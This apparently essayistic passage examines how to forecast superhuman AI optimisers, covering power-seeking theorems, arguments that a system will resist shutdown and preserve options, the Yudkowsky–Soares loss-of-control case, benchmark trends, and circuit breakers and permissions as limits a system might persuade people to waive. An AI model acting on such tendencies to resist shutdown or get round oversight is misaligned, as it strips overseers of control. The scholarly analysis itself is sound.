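V*(s) is the greatest total reward the agent can get starting from s. R(s) is the reward for s itself, which the formula subtracts because the agent gets it whatever it does next. The fraction in front converts the total into an average per step. Power in this sense is how well an agent could do from a given position, averaged over the goals it might have.

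Suppose the agent faces two doors. The left door leads to a room where the agent must stay forever. The right door leads to a hall with three rooms, and the agent must choose one and stay there. If each room's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, the left room has a power of 0.5, the average of a single draw, and the hall has a power of 0.75, the average of the highest of three draws. If the agent is patient enough to ignore its time in the hall, it goes right whenever the best of the four rooms is there, which happens three times in four.

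This doesn't depend on drawing rewards evenly between 0 and 1, because any four different rewards can go into the four rooms in 24 ways, and 18 of those put the best one on the right. Turner and colleagues extended the reasoning to larger environments. Suppose one choice leaves open all the options that another does, or an exact copy of them, plus others. Then at least as many reshufflings of any reward function favour the first choice as favour the second. In the video game Pac-Man, being caught by a ghost leaves only one final state, while escaping leaves many, so most reward functions favour escape.

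The proofs concern agents that choose perfectly, in environments with the right symmetry, and they treat all reshufflings alike. They establish only a tendency. Yampolskiy called instrumental goals universal and suggested that they all reduce to a single drive to become the most intelligent agent possible. The two-door example counts against universality, because in 6 of the 24 arrangements the agent does best by giving up its options and going left.

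### Gallow's objection

J. Dmitri Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), accepted that such tendencies exist but concluded that they give at best weak support to Bostrom's view that catastrophe is the default outcome of machine superintelligence. He imagined a superintelligent agent whose basic desires were drawn at random, and used decision theory to work out which choices it would favour. He found biases towards choices that leave less to chance, towards preserving the agent's desires, and towards choices that allow more choices later. He did not find any towards the other items on Bostrom's list.

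The other biases don't appear because the possible desires are symmetric. In a single decision between gathering resources and leaving them alone, randomly drawn desires are as likely to favour one as the other. For every possible agent that would prefer the mine dug, there is another that would prefer it undug. The bias appears only when the decision affects what the agent can choose afterwards.

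Even then the bias may not yield a useful forecast. Suppose that an agent can begin in 1,000 ways, of which 999 lead to one outcome each and one leads to a choice between two. If rewards are assigned at random, the start that leads to a choice is twice as likely to be the best as any other. But its probability of being the best is still only 2 in 1,001, so a forecaster who predicted that the agent would choose it would almost always be wrong.

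A defender of convergence can answer that the numbers are rarely so even. An agent that lets people switch it off makes no further choices, while one that keeps running may make millions. In the version with two doors, replacing the three rooms on the right with 99 would make the agent go right 99 per cent of the time. Resources are also useful largely because they allow more choices later. The bias towards later choices, the one bias Gallow accepts, may therefore be enough to support much of Bostrom's list.

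The defender can also reject the assumption that a system's targets are drawn at random. People build optimisers to get things done, and they discard the ones that have no more reason to be on than off. A system that has to deliver a parcel next week has a reason to have fuel and to still be working then. This is the better reply, because Gallow's symmetry depends on that assumption. But it makes convergence a prediction about the targets that training and selection tend to produce, and the forecaster needs evidence about those. Selection could also favour systems that accept shutdown, if their makers test for it and the test works.

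### The argument of the 2025 book

In his comment on Vinge's essay, which Yampolskiy quotes, Bostrom suggested a way to learn a superintelligence's target in advance. He reasoned that people will create the first superintelligence and can influence its values, so a forecaster could ask what the most influential people will want at that time. For each plausible set of values, the forecaster could then identify a state towards which the world would tend to move. Yudkowsky came to think that this method fails at the first step, because the makers of an AI will not succeed in choosing its goals.

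A central claim of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is that results are easier to predict than methods. The book's introduction, as quoted in Quirk's *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?*, separates hard calls about the future from easy ones. Nobody can predict which numbers a lottery player will choose or which will come up, but it is easy to predict that she won't win. Similarly, nobody can predict where each molecule of an ice cube will go in a glass of hot water, but it is easy to predict that the ice will melt. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares's easy call about AI is that by default people will lose control of a superhuman system.

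They reason that AI companies grow their systems by adjusting vast numbers of parameters, without understanding what results. A system grown this way will want things only loosely connected with what its makers rewarded. Very few of the things it might want would be best achieved in a world of flourishing people. Because the system is more capable than humanity, it will get what it wants, and people will lose their resources and then their lives.

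The book's companion website supports the last step with chess. *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?* says that we can predict that Stockfish 17 will win but not which moves it will make, and extends this to AIs that steer the real world. The extension requires the same conditions to hold there as in chess. Stockfish's superiority is established by ratings based on a great many games. No one has a comparable record for contests over the whole world, where the opponents include governments and other AIs, so this step depends on how much a gain in ability changes the result in such a domain.

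The claim that few targets would leave room for people depends on a different kind of reasoning, for which the lottery is the closer comparison. A lottery player loses because the losing combinations vastly outnumber the winning one and the draw treats them all alike, not because an optimiser steers her towards losing. Yudkowsky and Soares similarly think that the targets on which people do badly vastly outnumber the others. But an AI's target is not picked by a draw in which every target is equally likely, so one can infer little about the probable targets from a count of the possible ones until someone specifies how training selects among them. Gallow's random desires and Turner's reshuffled rewards raise the same difficulty.

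Yudkowsky and Soares can reply that a forecaster can make an easy call without knowing the exact odds, just as she can predict that a lottery ticket will lose without knowing which lottery it is for. If training gives a system's makers only loose control over its target, and human welfare requires a precise one, then on almost any reasonable way of assigning probabilities they will probably miss. Their opponents would have to show either that training controls the target more closely, or that a wide range of targets would leave people reasonably well off. Both are questions about how particular systems come to have their targets, and knowing that an optimiser is more capable than the forecaster doesn't settle them.

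## The view that trends and hard limits are enough

Some forecasters would avoid the question of an AI's target. They assume that measured performance will keep improving at about the same rate, and use science and economics to work out what no system could achieve. Similarly, a factory manager whose output has risen by 5 per cent a year for a decade can order next year's packaging without knowing which machine the engineers will improve.

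Forecasters who hold this view use trends to estimate results and hard limits to set an upper bound. It is possible to accept one without the other, and some people who put great weight on limits distrust the measurements behind the trends.

### Extrapolating performance

A single benchmark, or standard set of test problems, is a poor basis for a long trend because further gains don't show once models score close to 100 per cent. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, introduced the Epoch Capabilities Index in October 2025 to address this. The index combines at least four benchmark scores for each model, drawn from more than three dozen benchmarks. According to Globaia, which charts the data, the method estimates a capability score for each model and a difficulty for each benchmark, using the models that took several of the same tests. It resembles Elo chess ratings, with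 benchmarks in place of opponents, and as with Elo, only the differences between scores are meaningful. Epoch AI sets the scale by fixing Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150.

The forecast is then a straight line. Using data up to the end of 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the best score had risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024. GPT-5 came out in August 2025 with its score of 150, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra about 13 months later. A forecaster would have expected the best model at that point to score

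150 + 15 × 13/12 ≈ 166

Epoch did give Astra a score of 166, as Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. The forecaster could have made her prediction without knowing anything about how OpenAI would build the model. The closeness of the match was partly luck, since Epoch's 90 per cent ranges for the leading models of mid-2026 are about six points wide. The index also averages over differences between fields. Astra scored 170 on mathematics but 164 on software engineering, where Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 led with 167.

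Epoch AI has since put the pace at 14 points a year from September 2024 onwards. *GPT-5.2*, an undated Epoch AI page, gives 173 as the highest score now in Epoch AI's listings. If a model from November 2026 earned that score, it is about four points above the old trend line, or three months ahead of it.

Scores on individual benchmarks rise much less steadily. On ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, OpenAI's score rose from 17.6 to 52.9 per cent in the four weeks between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 lands to top Google's Gemini 3 in the AI benchmark game*. The same two models are less than four points apart on Epoch's index, or about three months of ordinary progress. On the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, Anthropic's Opus 4.5 scored below 10 per cent in early 2026 and Claude Fable 5 scored 88 per cent a few months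 later, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. Between the releases of those two models, the best score on the index rose by about nine points, only slightly faster than usual.

Steady progress can produce such jumps because most of the problems in a benchmark are of similar difficulty. Suppose that a model with capability C has this chance of solving a problem of difficulty D:

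chance = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.3 × (C − D)))

A model whose capability is ten points below the benchmark's difficulty solves about 5 per cent of the problems, one five points below solves 18 per cent, and one five points above solves 82 per cent. When capability rises at a steady 15 points a year, the score climbs from 18 to 82 per cent in eight months. A forecaster who watches only this benchmark will see almost no change for years and then a sudden jump. If the skill she cares about behaves like the benchmark, its jump will surprise her even if she tracks a smooth capability index, unless she also knows how difficult the task is.

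Test conditions also affect scores. On ARC-AGI-3, in which a model has to work out the rules of unfamiliar games, Astra scored 62.7 per cent on the standard version and 99.9 per cent on a version that let it keep its reasoning from one move to the next. The Business Standard article *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* pointed out that the model was the same in both runs.

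METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, uses a measure that is easier to interpret. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, then finds the length of task that a model completes half the time. This length is the model's time horizon. If the horizon starts at h₀ and doubles every d months, then after t months it will be

h = h₀ × 2^(t/d)

With a doubling time of four months, a one-hour horizon becomes eight hours after a year and 64 hours after two. In May 2026 METR put the horizon of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, at 16 hours or more, and warned that its tasks could not reliably measure longer horizons. METR then added longer and more open-ended tasks, and published the results in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The paper's full title also describes these capabilities as "getting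 harder to measure".

### Why a trend might hold

A straight-line forecast made in April 2024 would have done badly. Until then the best score on Epoch's index had risen by about eight points a year, and GPT-4 Turbo led with 127.6. At that pace the best model of September 2026 would have scored about 147, which is 19 points too low. Epoch AI noted that the acceleration roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Someone who understood what such models would make possible might have anticipated the change, but no one could have done so from the scores alone.

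In an online discussion in late 2021, Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment, argued about how far to trust such trends. Christiano expected progress towards very powerful AI to be fairly smooth. Yudkowsky pointed to EfficientZero, a program that had learned to play Atari video games from only 100,000 frames. By one estimate, the best comparable version of DeepMind's earlier program MuZero would have needed four times as many. Yudkowsky thought that a leap of this size, in research he considered central to AI, might refute Christiano's view outright.

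Christiano answered with two rules of thumb: he would be surprised by a giant jump on a problem where many people are making slow, steady progress, and many people will usually be working on a problem that is worth a lot of money. Few had worked on learning Atari games from so little data. The previous record belonged to a small academic group, and EfficientZero largely combined that group's way of predicting the game with MuZero's way of searching ahead. Christiano guessed that efficiency had improved fourfold one year and twofold the next, so he did not find another fourfold gain astonishing. He also objected to citing isolated jumps. A forecaster who gives such events a 10 per cent chance should expect to see some, and has to weigh them against all the cases of modest progress.

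Yudkowsky replied that the work leading to world-changing AI might come from a neglected area of research, in which case Christiano's rules would allow a huge leap there too. Christiano agreed that his view depended on this not happening. He expected anything close to transformative AI to have far more work behind it than the language models of 2021. A major application that came from a clever insight in an uncrowded field would be serious evidence against his view.

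Christiano extends a trend line and argues that it should be smooth because competitors collect each small gain as soon as it comes within reach. The forecaster still needs no insight into the solutions, but she does need to know how many people are looking for them. The record since 2021 fits his account fairly well, because language models drew enormous investment and the index has climbed without a giant jump. But his rules didn't predict that the pace would nearly double in 2024, and a forecaster planning two years ahead needs to know the pace.

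The pace may have changed again. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), researchers with unusual access to the company studied how much AI was speeding up its work. According to the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, they concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. They thought AI's own contribution to research probably accounted for most of the increase. The evidence includes models that Anthropic has not released, and Mowshowitz says someone who looked only at released models could still argue that the pace had not changed, apart from a single step up. Outsiders can't check the findings because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR also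 said that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

If the conclusion is right, Vinge's worry about forecasts based on a record in which humans made every invention applies again. The trend would then depend partly on the abilities of the systems whose progress it measures.

### How forecasts of AI have fared

Experts have tended to underestimate AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys AI specialists and forecasters with strong records, concluded in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggested its median expert was substantially underestimating progress. METR's assessment also surprised people close to the subject. Mowshowitz wrote that METR's own team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 that year.

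Forecasts of what AI can do at work have erred in the other direction. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that people who extrapolate from METR's chart greatly overestimate the length of real research task that an AI can complete. His evidence includes figures from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) on its own staff's use of AI agents. Between March and October 2026, the agents' estimated success rate rose from 23 to 46 per cent on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks of four to eight hours. A model with a horizon of 16 hours on METR's tasks should complete most of those that take four hours. The comparison is rough because the models and tasks differ, but the gap is large.

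Naam explains this by saying that test designers favour tasks a computer can mark as right or wrong, and much real work can't be marked that way. METR's November update supports him. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Epoch's Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from the organisation's own work. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, including the two at the top of its index.

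The two errors are compatible, because the experts underestimated test scores, while the people Naam criticises overestimated how much those scores would mean outside the tests. A forecaster can correct for this by extrapolating success at real tasks rather than test scores. OpenAI's figures for such tasks at least doubled in seven months, so this forecast would start lower but still rise quickly. She would have to forecast different kinds of work separately, since the agents succeeded 79 per cent of the time at monitoring the training of a model, but only 25 per cent at writing code for the systems that run models for users.

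### Limits on any solution

Some facts about the world let a forecaster put a ceiling on results without knowing anything about the method. The best examples come from physics. An engine that turns heat into work can convert at most this fraction of the heat:

1 − T_cold / T_hot

Both temperatures are measured from absolute zero, so with steam at 600°C (873 kelvin) and cooling water at 20°C (293 kelvin), the limit is about 66 per cent. An engineer can be confident that this limit holds for every heat engine anyone will ever design to work between these temperatures, including designs he couldn't understand.

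Computation imposes limits of a different kind. A 128-bit secret key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, so a machine that tried a billion billion keys a second would take about ten trillion years to try them all. But this rules out only trying the keys one by one. Nobody has proved that common ciphers have no faster attack, and mathematicians already know that a large enough quantum computer could break RSA, which relies on the difficulty of factoring large numbers. In late 2026 three US government bodies issued a joint statement about recent advances in cryptography, and eight technology companies joined the government in urging a rapid move to ciphers designed to resist quantum computers. Mowshowitz, in *AI #197*, put off a full account until the facts were clearer. For a forecaster, computational hardness is a well-tested conjecture, which is weaker than a law of physics.

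In a chaotic system, a small error in measuring the starting state grows until the prediction is useless. If errors in a weather forecast double every two days, a forecaster who measures the atmosphere a thousand times more precisely can forecast only about twenty days further ahead, because ten doublings multiply an error by about a thousand. A further thousandfold improvement adds another twenty days. The same arithmetic applies to any optimiser, however capable, whose plan depends on predicting the weather months ahead.

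Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, looked for limits of this sort on an AI's ability to improve itself. He started from a formula of Bostrom's, in which the rate at which intelligence I grows is the effort going into improving it, O, divided by its resistance to improvement, R:

dI/dt = O / R

If a system puts more effort into improving itself as it becomes more intelligent, while its resistance to improvement (R) stays the same, its intelligence grows exponentially. Benthall pointed out that R might also rise, because a system would make the easy improvements first. If effort and R both rise in proportion to intelligence, their ratio approaches a constant and growth becomes linear.

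He then asked whether R would rise for prediction, a skill that almost any plan requires. Bayes' rule is the correct way to revise beliefs in the light of data, and a system that follows it might try to improve its predictions in four ways. It can calculate more accurately, until its calculations are exact. It can calculate faster, up to the limit of its hardware. It can't improve its prior, meaning the beliefs it starts from, because choosing a better one intelligently would require data. It can get more informative data, but observing the world takes time and resources.

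Benthall concluded that worries about an intelligence explosion were misplaced, although he admitted that his argument was not decisive. His argument shows that a system can't become an ever better predictor just by rewriting its own code, but not how much it could improve before it reaches the hard limits. Present systems might be making far less than the best possible use of the data they already have, and a system that could buy hardware and run experiments would not have to rely on rewriting its code. His most useful point for a forecaster is that an optimiser's progress may depend on how quickly it can collect data, which an outsider can often estimate.

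### Power, adoption and irreducible error

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor developed this idea much further in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They accept that AI's capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, but they expect its effects on the world to lag behind, with the economic and social transformation taking decades.

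One reason is that experiments outside a computer are slow. DeepMind's program AlphaZero played chess against itself and became better than any person within hours. The developers of self-driving cars used a similar cycle of testing and improvement, but it took them more than two decades, because a car that makes mistakes on the road can kill people. New medicines and economic policies also have to be tested on people, and Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that societies will or should let AI developers speed up such trials very much.

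Adoption is slow too. On this view, people and institutions change their habits slowly, even when a new product reaches everyone at once. Electric generators had little effect on productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first power station, because factory owners gained little until they redesigned their buildings and reorganised the work. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults were using generative AI, but so infrequently that it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. The 2024 figures are now two years old.

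Narayanan and Kapoor's deeper argument rests on a distinction between intelligence and power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. Modern people hardly differ biologically from their distant ancestors, but their knowledge, tools and institutions let them alter the planet's climate, which their ancestors could not do. Narayanan and Kapoor infer that a very capable AI need not be powerful, because people decide which tools, money and permissions to give it. They also see no useful sense in which an AI could be more intelligent than people with AI to help them. Chess is an exception, since a person with an engine can hardly do better than play the engine's moves, but they attribute this to speed and think few real tasks are like it.

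If a comparison between humans and AI counts people using AI as the human side, every improvement in AI improves both sides. The human side can then stay level even when the people contribute almost nothing, as in chess. Whether people keep control depends on whether they can judge the AI's advice, which the comparison doesn't measure.

In many areas, Narayanan and Kapoor add, people already perform close to the best level possible. What remains is irreducible error, the part of prediction error that no skill can remove because the process itself is random or chaotic. Suppose an event really has a probability p, and a forecaster says q. If her penalty is the squared difference between q and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, then her average penalty is

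p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

Only the second term depends on her skill. If p is 0.6 and she says 0.7, her average penalty is 0.24 + 0.01, or 0.25. Even a perfect forecaster would average 0.24, which is only slightly better.

On this basis, Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams with simple automated tools, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. They also predict that it will not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. They stress "against their own interests" because experiments on persuasion usually ask people to change an opinion or give up a small sum, so participants have little to lose. They make some allowance for human failings such as poor calibration and limited patience, but don't say how much.

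The formula doesn't show how large the irreducible part is. For someone who sees only the coin, p is 0.5. Someone who could measure the coin's speed and spin as it left the thumb might put p close to 0 or 1, and most of the error would disappear. Irreducible error therefore depends on the information available, and human forecasters who have stopped improving may have reached the limit of their own methods rather than the limit of what can be predicted. Contests between people and AI systems can test both predictions.

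### What a trend or a limit leaves out

The main objection to this view is that a forecaster can't tell from a trend in ability what the ability will bring about. Suppose she knows that, within two years, an AI will be able to finish programming projects that take a person a month. She still doesn't know whether it will repair security flaws or exploit them, and its position on the index will be the same either way. The methods she can't foresee may also have side effects, which no benchmark measures.

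Limits have a matching weakness, because a limit constrains an optimiser only if it applies to every route to the target. The efficiency limit on heat engines doesn't apply to a fuel cell, which makes electricity from fuel without burning it. A thief who can't break a cipher may find the password on a note stuck to the monitor. A farmer who can't predict the rain can build a greenhouse. Slow adoption delays only plans that need people to adopt something, and a computer virus spreads without their consent. A forecaster with an incomplete list of routes can't tell whether a limit applies to all of them.

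Defenders of the view can reply that they use a trend only to estimate roughly when a system will be able to do something, not to identify its target. The forecaster can then ask who will control the system and what they will want. She doesn't need to know every route to the target if she can find a bottleneck that all the routes share. She can also rely on limits that people impose, not just natural ones. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend giving each system only the access its task requires, and installing circuit breakers that stop it automatically when it crosses a safety threshold. A program that can't move money can't pay a bribe, so the forecaster doesn't need to predict how it would use one. Narayanan and Kapoor also limit how far ahead they claim to see. Early in the Industrial Revolution, they write, people could usefully have prepared for an industrial world, but trying to predict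 electricity or computers would have been futile.

This is a good reply for systems whose access people actually control. But the limits nobody can get round, such as the conservation of energy, permit almost everything a forecaster might fear. The limits that would rule those things out are mostly human ones, such as permissions, regulations and people's caution about change, and they hold only while the people responsible keep enforcing them. A system that could talk those people into making exceptions could get round all of these limits, so Narayanan and Kapoor's argument depends much more on their prediction about persuasion than on the one about elections. They acknowledge that control will be far easier if superhuman persuasion proves to be an unfounded concern.

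## The view that unmodelled outcomes need their own probability

A forecaster who relies on permissions and regulations to constrain an optimiser has to think of the ways round them, and she will probably miss some. She can allow for this by assigning some probability to the catch-all, which covers every outcome she has not listed.

Suppose a chess organiser is sure that a player is getting his moves from an engine and wants to know how. She gives 50 per cent to a hidden earpiece, 30 per cent to signals from a friend in the audience and 20 per cent to a phone in the toilets. These add up to 100 per cent, which leaves nothing for any other method, such as a bribed referee who passes on the moves. She didn't think of that method, but her forecast is the same as if she had ruled it out. If she reserves 10 per cent for methods she hasn't thought of, her other figures fall proportionally to 45,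 27 and 18 per cent.

The catch-all differs from the "other causes" in an insurer's tables. The insurer can count the fires in that category from its records, but the organiser knows nothing about the methods she hasn't thought of, including how many there are.

### The grain of truth problem

A forecaster's hypotheses contain a grain of truth if the correct one is among them. The professional forecaster Sempere, in *Memo on the grain of truth problem*, pointed out that if it isn't, she can't revise her beliefs in the usual way. Bayes' rule gives the probability of a hypothesis A after she sees evidence B:

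P(A | B) = P(A) × P(B | A) / P(B)

If a forecaster never thought of hypothesis A, its starting probability is in effect zero. Zero multiplied by anything is zero, so no evidence can raise it. If she observes something, B, that none of her hypotheses allows, P(B) is also zero, and Bayes' rule requires her to divide by zero.

The failure is harder to notice when her hypotheses give the evidence a low probability but don't rule it out. Suppose the organiser scans the players for devices, locks up all phones and clears the audience, yet the player's moves still match the engine's. She thinks this had a 1 per cent chance if he has an earpiece, and a 0.1 per cent chance under each of her other two hypotheses. Bayes' rule then makes her 91 per cent sure of the earpiece, although the referee is the culprit. The rule compares only the hypotheses she has listed, so the least bad of them gets nearly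 all the probability.

Suppose she had reserved 10 per cent for the catch-all and given an unlisted method an even chance of getting past her precautions. The same evidence would raise the catch-all to 91 per cent, and she would start looking for a new explanation. Even a reserve of 1 per cent would rise to 48 per cent. So for a forecaster who can keep learning, having some reserve matters more than its exact size. But she had to invent the even chance, because a hypothesis with no content implies nothing about the evidence. Opponents of the catch-all think nobody can justify such numbers.

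Sempere suspects that the problem is systematic, because one forecaster has much less thinking power than all the people whose actions she is trying to predict. He also finds it hard to see how he will solve a problem long before he solves it, and foreseeing a more capable mind's solution should be harder still. His example is Yevgeny Prigozhin, the Russian mercenary leader, whose march on Moscow and decision to stop were both hard to foresee.

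He also lists influential accounts of AI that each missed something. Ray Kurzweil expected nanotechnology that has not arrived. Robin Hanson wrote about a world in which the first AIs are digital copies of particular people. Eric Drexler expected many specialist systems, but language models turned out to be generalists. Such a list can go out of date, because some forecasts that seem wrong may only be early. Sempere counted Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* as a failure because AI had so far been much more of a tool than an agent, but companies now give AI agents tasks that would take a person several hours.

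Sempere considered several remedies and found drawbacks in all of them. One is for forecasters to state the conditions under which their models apply. When the statistician Nate Silver published the chance of a Biden win, he was giving the chance that Biden would win if he and Trump were the candidates, and Biden later withdrew. Stating the condition is a good habit, but it wouldn't have helped anyone foresee the withdrawal.

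She can also use mathematical safeguards. If her hypotheses gave a very low probability to what she has just seen, she can treat that as a warning. The organiser's original three hypotheses together gave only a 0.55 per cent chance that the cheating would continue, which should have made her doubt the list. Another safeguard is to plan for the worst of the relevant hypotheses. Sempere warned that these techniques may need a precisely specified model and often don't work well for forecasts based on judgement.

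Trying harder to find the missing hypothesis also has problems. Exhaustive lists tend to become very messy or too abstract, and a real event can fall on the boundary between two categories. Sempere asked whether an attack on a plastics factory would count as an attack on Iran's nuclear programme. He preferred to watch events closely and form new hypotheses from them, although this takes a lot of work. The forecaster can also accept surprises and build the ability to react quickly. Sempere did not suggest how much probability to set aside for the catch-all.

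### When the argument itself may be wrong

The size of the probability reserved for unmodelled outcomes matters most when someone claims that an event is almost impossible. In *Probing the Improbable*, Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) considered a scientific report that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. They argued that this figure is the chance of the catastrophe assuming that the report's argument is sound.

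Let X mean that the catastrophe happens and A that the argument is sound. Either A is true or it is false, so P(X) is the probability that X happens and A is true, plus the probability that X happens and A is false. The probability of two things happening together is the probability of one multiplied by the probability of the other given the first. Therefore

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A)

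The report provides only P(X | A), here one in a billion. Suppose the argument looks very solid, with only a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and that the catastrophe has only a one in a thousand chance of happening even if it is. Then

P(X) = 10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁶

The total is just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw. A lower figure in the report would therefore make little difference. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ that black holes made by the Large Hadron Collider would cause a disaster. If the other numbers stayed the same, replacing the report's one in a billion with 10⁻⁴⁰ would lower the total by about a tenth of one per cent.

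Ord and colleagues thought a one-in-a-thousand chance of a flaw was optimistic. They cited an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1 and 1 per cent of biomedical papers if every paper received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Hospital staff get the dose wrong in about 1 to 2 per cent of cases, even though a mistake can kill.

They divided the possible flaws into three types. A calculation may be wrong, as when NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones. The model may leave something out. The designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954 expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because they had neglected reactions involving lithium-7. Or the underlying theory may be inadequate. Lord Kelvin calculated from the flow of heat that the Earth was 20 to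 40 million years old, before anyone knew that radioactive decay produces heat inside it.

Kelvin's mistake matters to forecasters who rely on hard limits, because a limit derived from physics is only as reliable as the physics and the description of the situation. There is very little doubt about a limit that follows from a well-tested law such as the conservation of energy, but more about one that depends on a long chain of reasoning about an unfamiliar system, even if every step uses good physics.

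Physicists assessed whether the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, at Brookhaven National Laboratory, might create strange matter, a hypothetical substance that could convert the whole planet into more of itself. They put the risk at less than two in a billion for each year of operation. Their safety case had about 30 steps. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3 per cent, more than a million times the estimated risk.

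The physicists' argument did have a flaw. They had taken reassurance from the fact that planets and stars have survived billions of years of high-energy cosmic rays. In 2005, when the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that observers would find themselves on a surviving planet no matter how rare survival was. But when they corrected for this, they put the risk at less than one in a trillion a year, lower than the original figure. This supports the claim that flaws are common, but it also shows why a forecaster shouldn't assume that a flaw makes the catastrophe likely.

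That second number, P(X | not A), is the hardest to estimate. In the example, if it were one in ten, the total would be about one in 10,000. If it were one in a billion, the total would be almost exactly the report's own figure. Ord and colleagues acknowledged that people have very little idea what value to give it, and used the formula mainly to show how much people assume when they claim something is safe. If society would accept 1,000 expected deaths from the Large Hadron Collider, for example, then with 6.5 billion people alive at the time, the chance of destroying the Earth would have to be below about 1.5 in ten million. Even if the safety argument had only a one in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15 per cent. They thought nobody should assume a value that low without an argument for it.

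They argued that the reasoning doesn't prohibit everything, even though nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't end the world. No plausible mechanism connects the pencil to a catastrophe, they said, so *not* dropping it seems just as likely to cause one, and the two possibilities cancel out. They also applied the formula to their own paper. Even if there were a 90 per cent chance that they were wrong and that the report's one in a billion should be taken at face value, the remaining 10 per cent would raise the estimate to about one in ten million.

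Adding independent arguments can reduce the risk from a flaw in any one of them. The main safety analysis of black holes at the Large Hadron Collider argued that they would evaporate, that any that did not would be unlikely to lose their electric charge, and that observations of dense stars ruled out stable, neutral ones that could consume the Earth quickly. If two arguments each have a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and the flaws are independent, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. But arguments can share a weakness, as safety systems can. At the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama, one fire damaged all five emergency cooling systems because their cables ran close together.

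Doubt about an argument also lowers very high probabilities. A forecaster may be 99.9 per cent sure that a superior optimiser will reach its target, by analogy with a chess engine playing an amateur. If she thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the analogy fails, and would give the optimiser an even chance in that case, her estimate should be 0.9 × 0.999 + 0.1 × 0.5, or about 95 per cent. The catch-all therefore weakens confident predictions of disaster as well as of safety.

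### How much people leave out

*Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978) reports the best-known experiment on incomplete lists. Participants were given a fault tree, a diagram that sorts the possible causes of a failure into branches, for a car that wouldn't start. The full tree had six main branches, such as the battery and the fuel system, and a seventh for all other problems. The instructions warned that the main categories probably did not cover every possibility. Participants estimated how many of every 100 starting failures belonged to each branch. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) also describes the design.

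One group of students saw the full tree, and two smaller groups each saw a tree with three of the main branches removed. If the smaller groups had allowed properly for the missing causes, they would have moved all of the probability of the removed branches to "all other problems". They moved only a small part of it, as the table shows. The researchers also tested professional mechanics with an average of about 15 years' experience.

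| Group and missing branches | "Other" on full tree | "Other" if fully adjusted | "Other" on pruned tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students: starting system, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 46.8% | 14.0% |
| Students: battery, fuel, engine | 7.8% | 61.1% | 22.7% |
| Mechanics: starting system, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 44.1% | 21.5% |

Slovic and colleagues described the mechanics as almost as insensitive to the omissions as ordinary people, but their figures suggest a somewhat larger difference. With the same branches missing, students moved about 16 per cent of the missing probability to "other" and mechanics about 41 per cent, although there were only 29 mechanics altogether. A later study, *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, also found that people who knew more about the subject were less biased but did not adjust fully. Expertise seems to help, but the mechanics already knew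 every cause that the researchers had removed, whereas someone forecasting a more capable optimiser may be missing causes they could not think of however long they tried.

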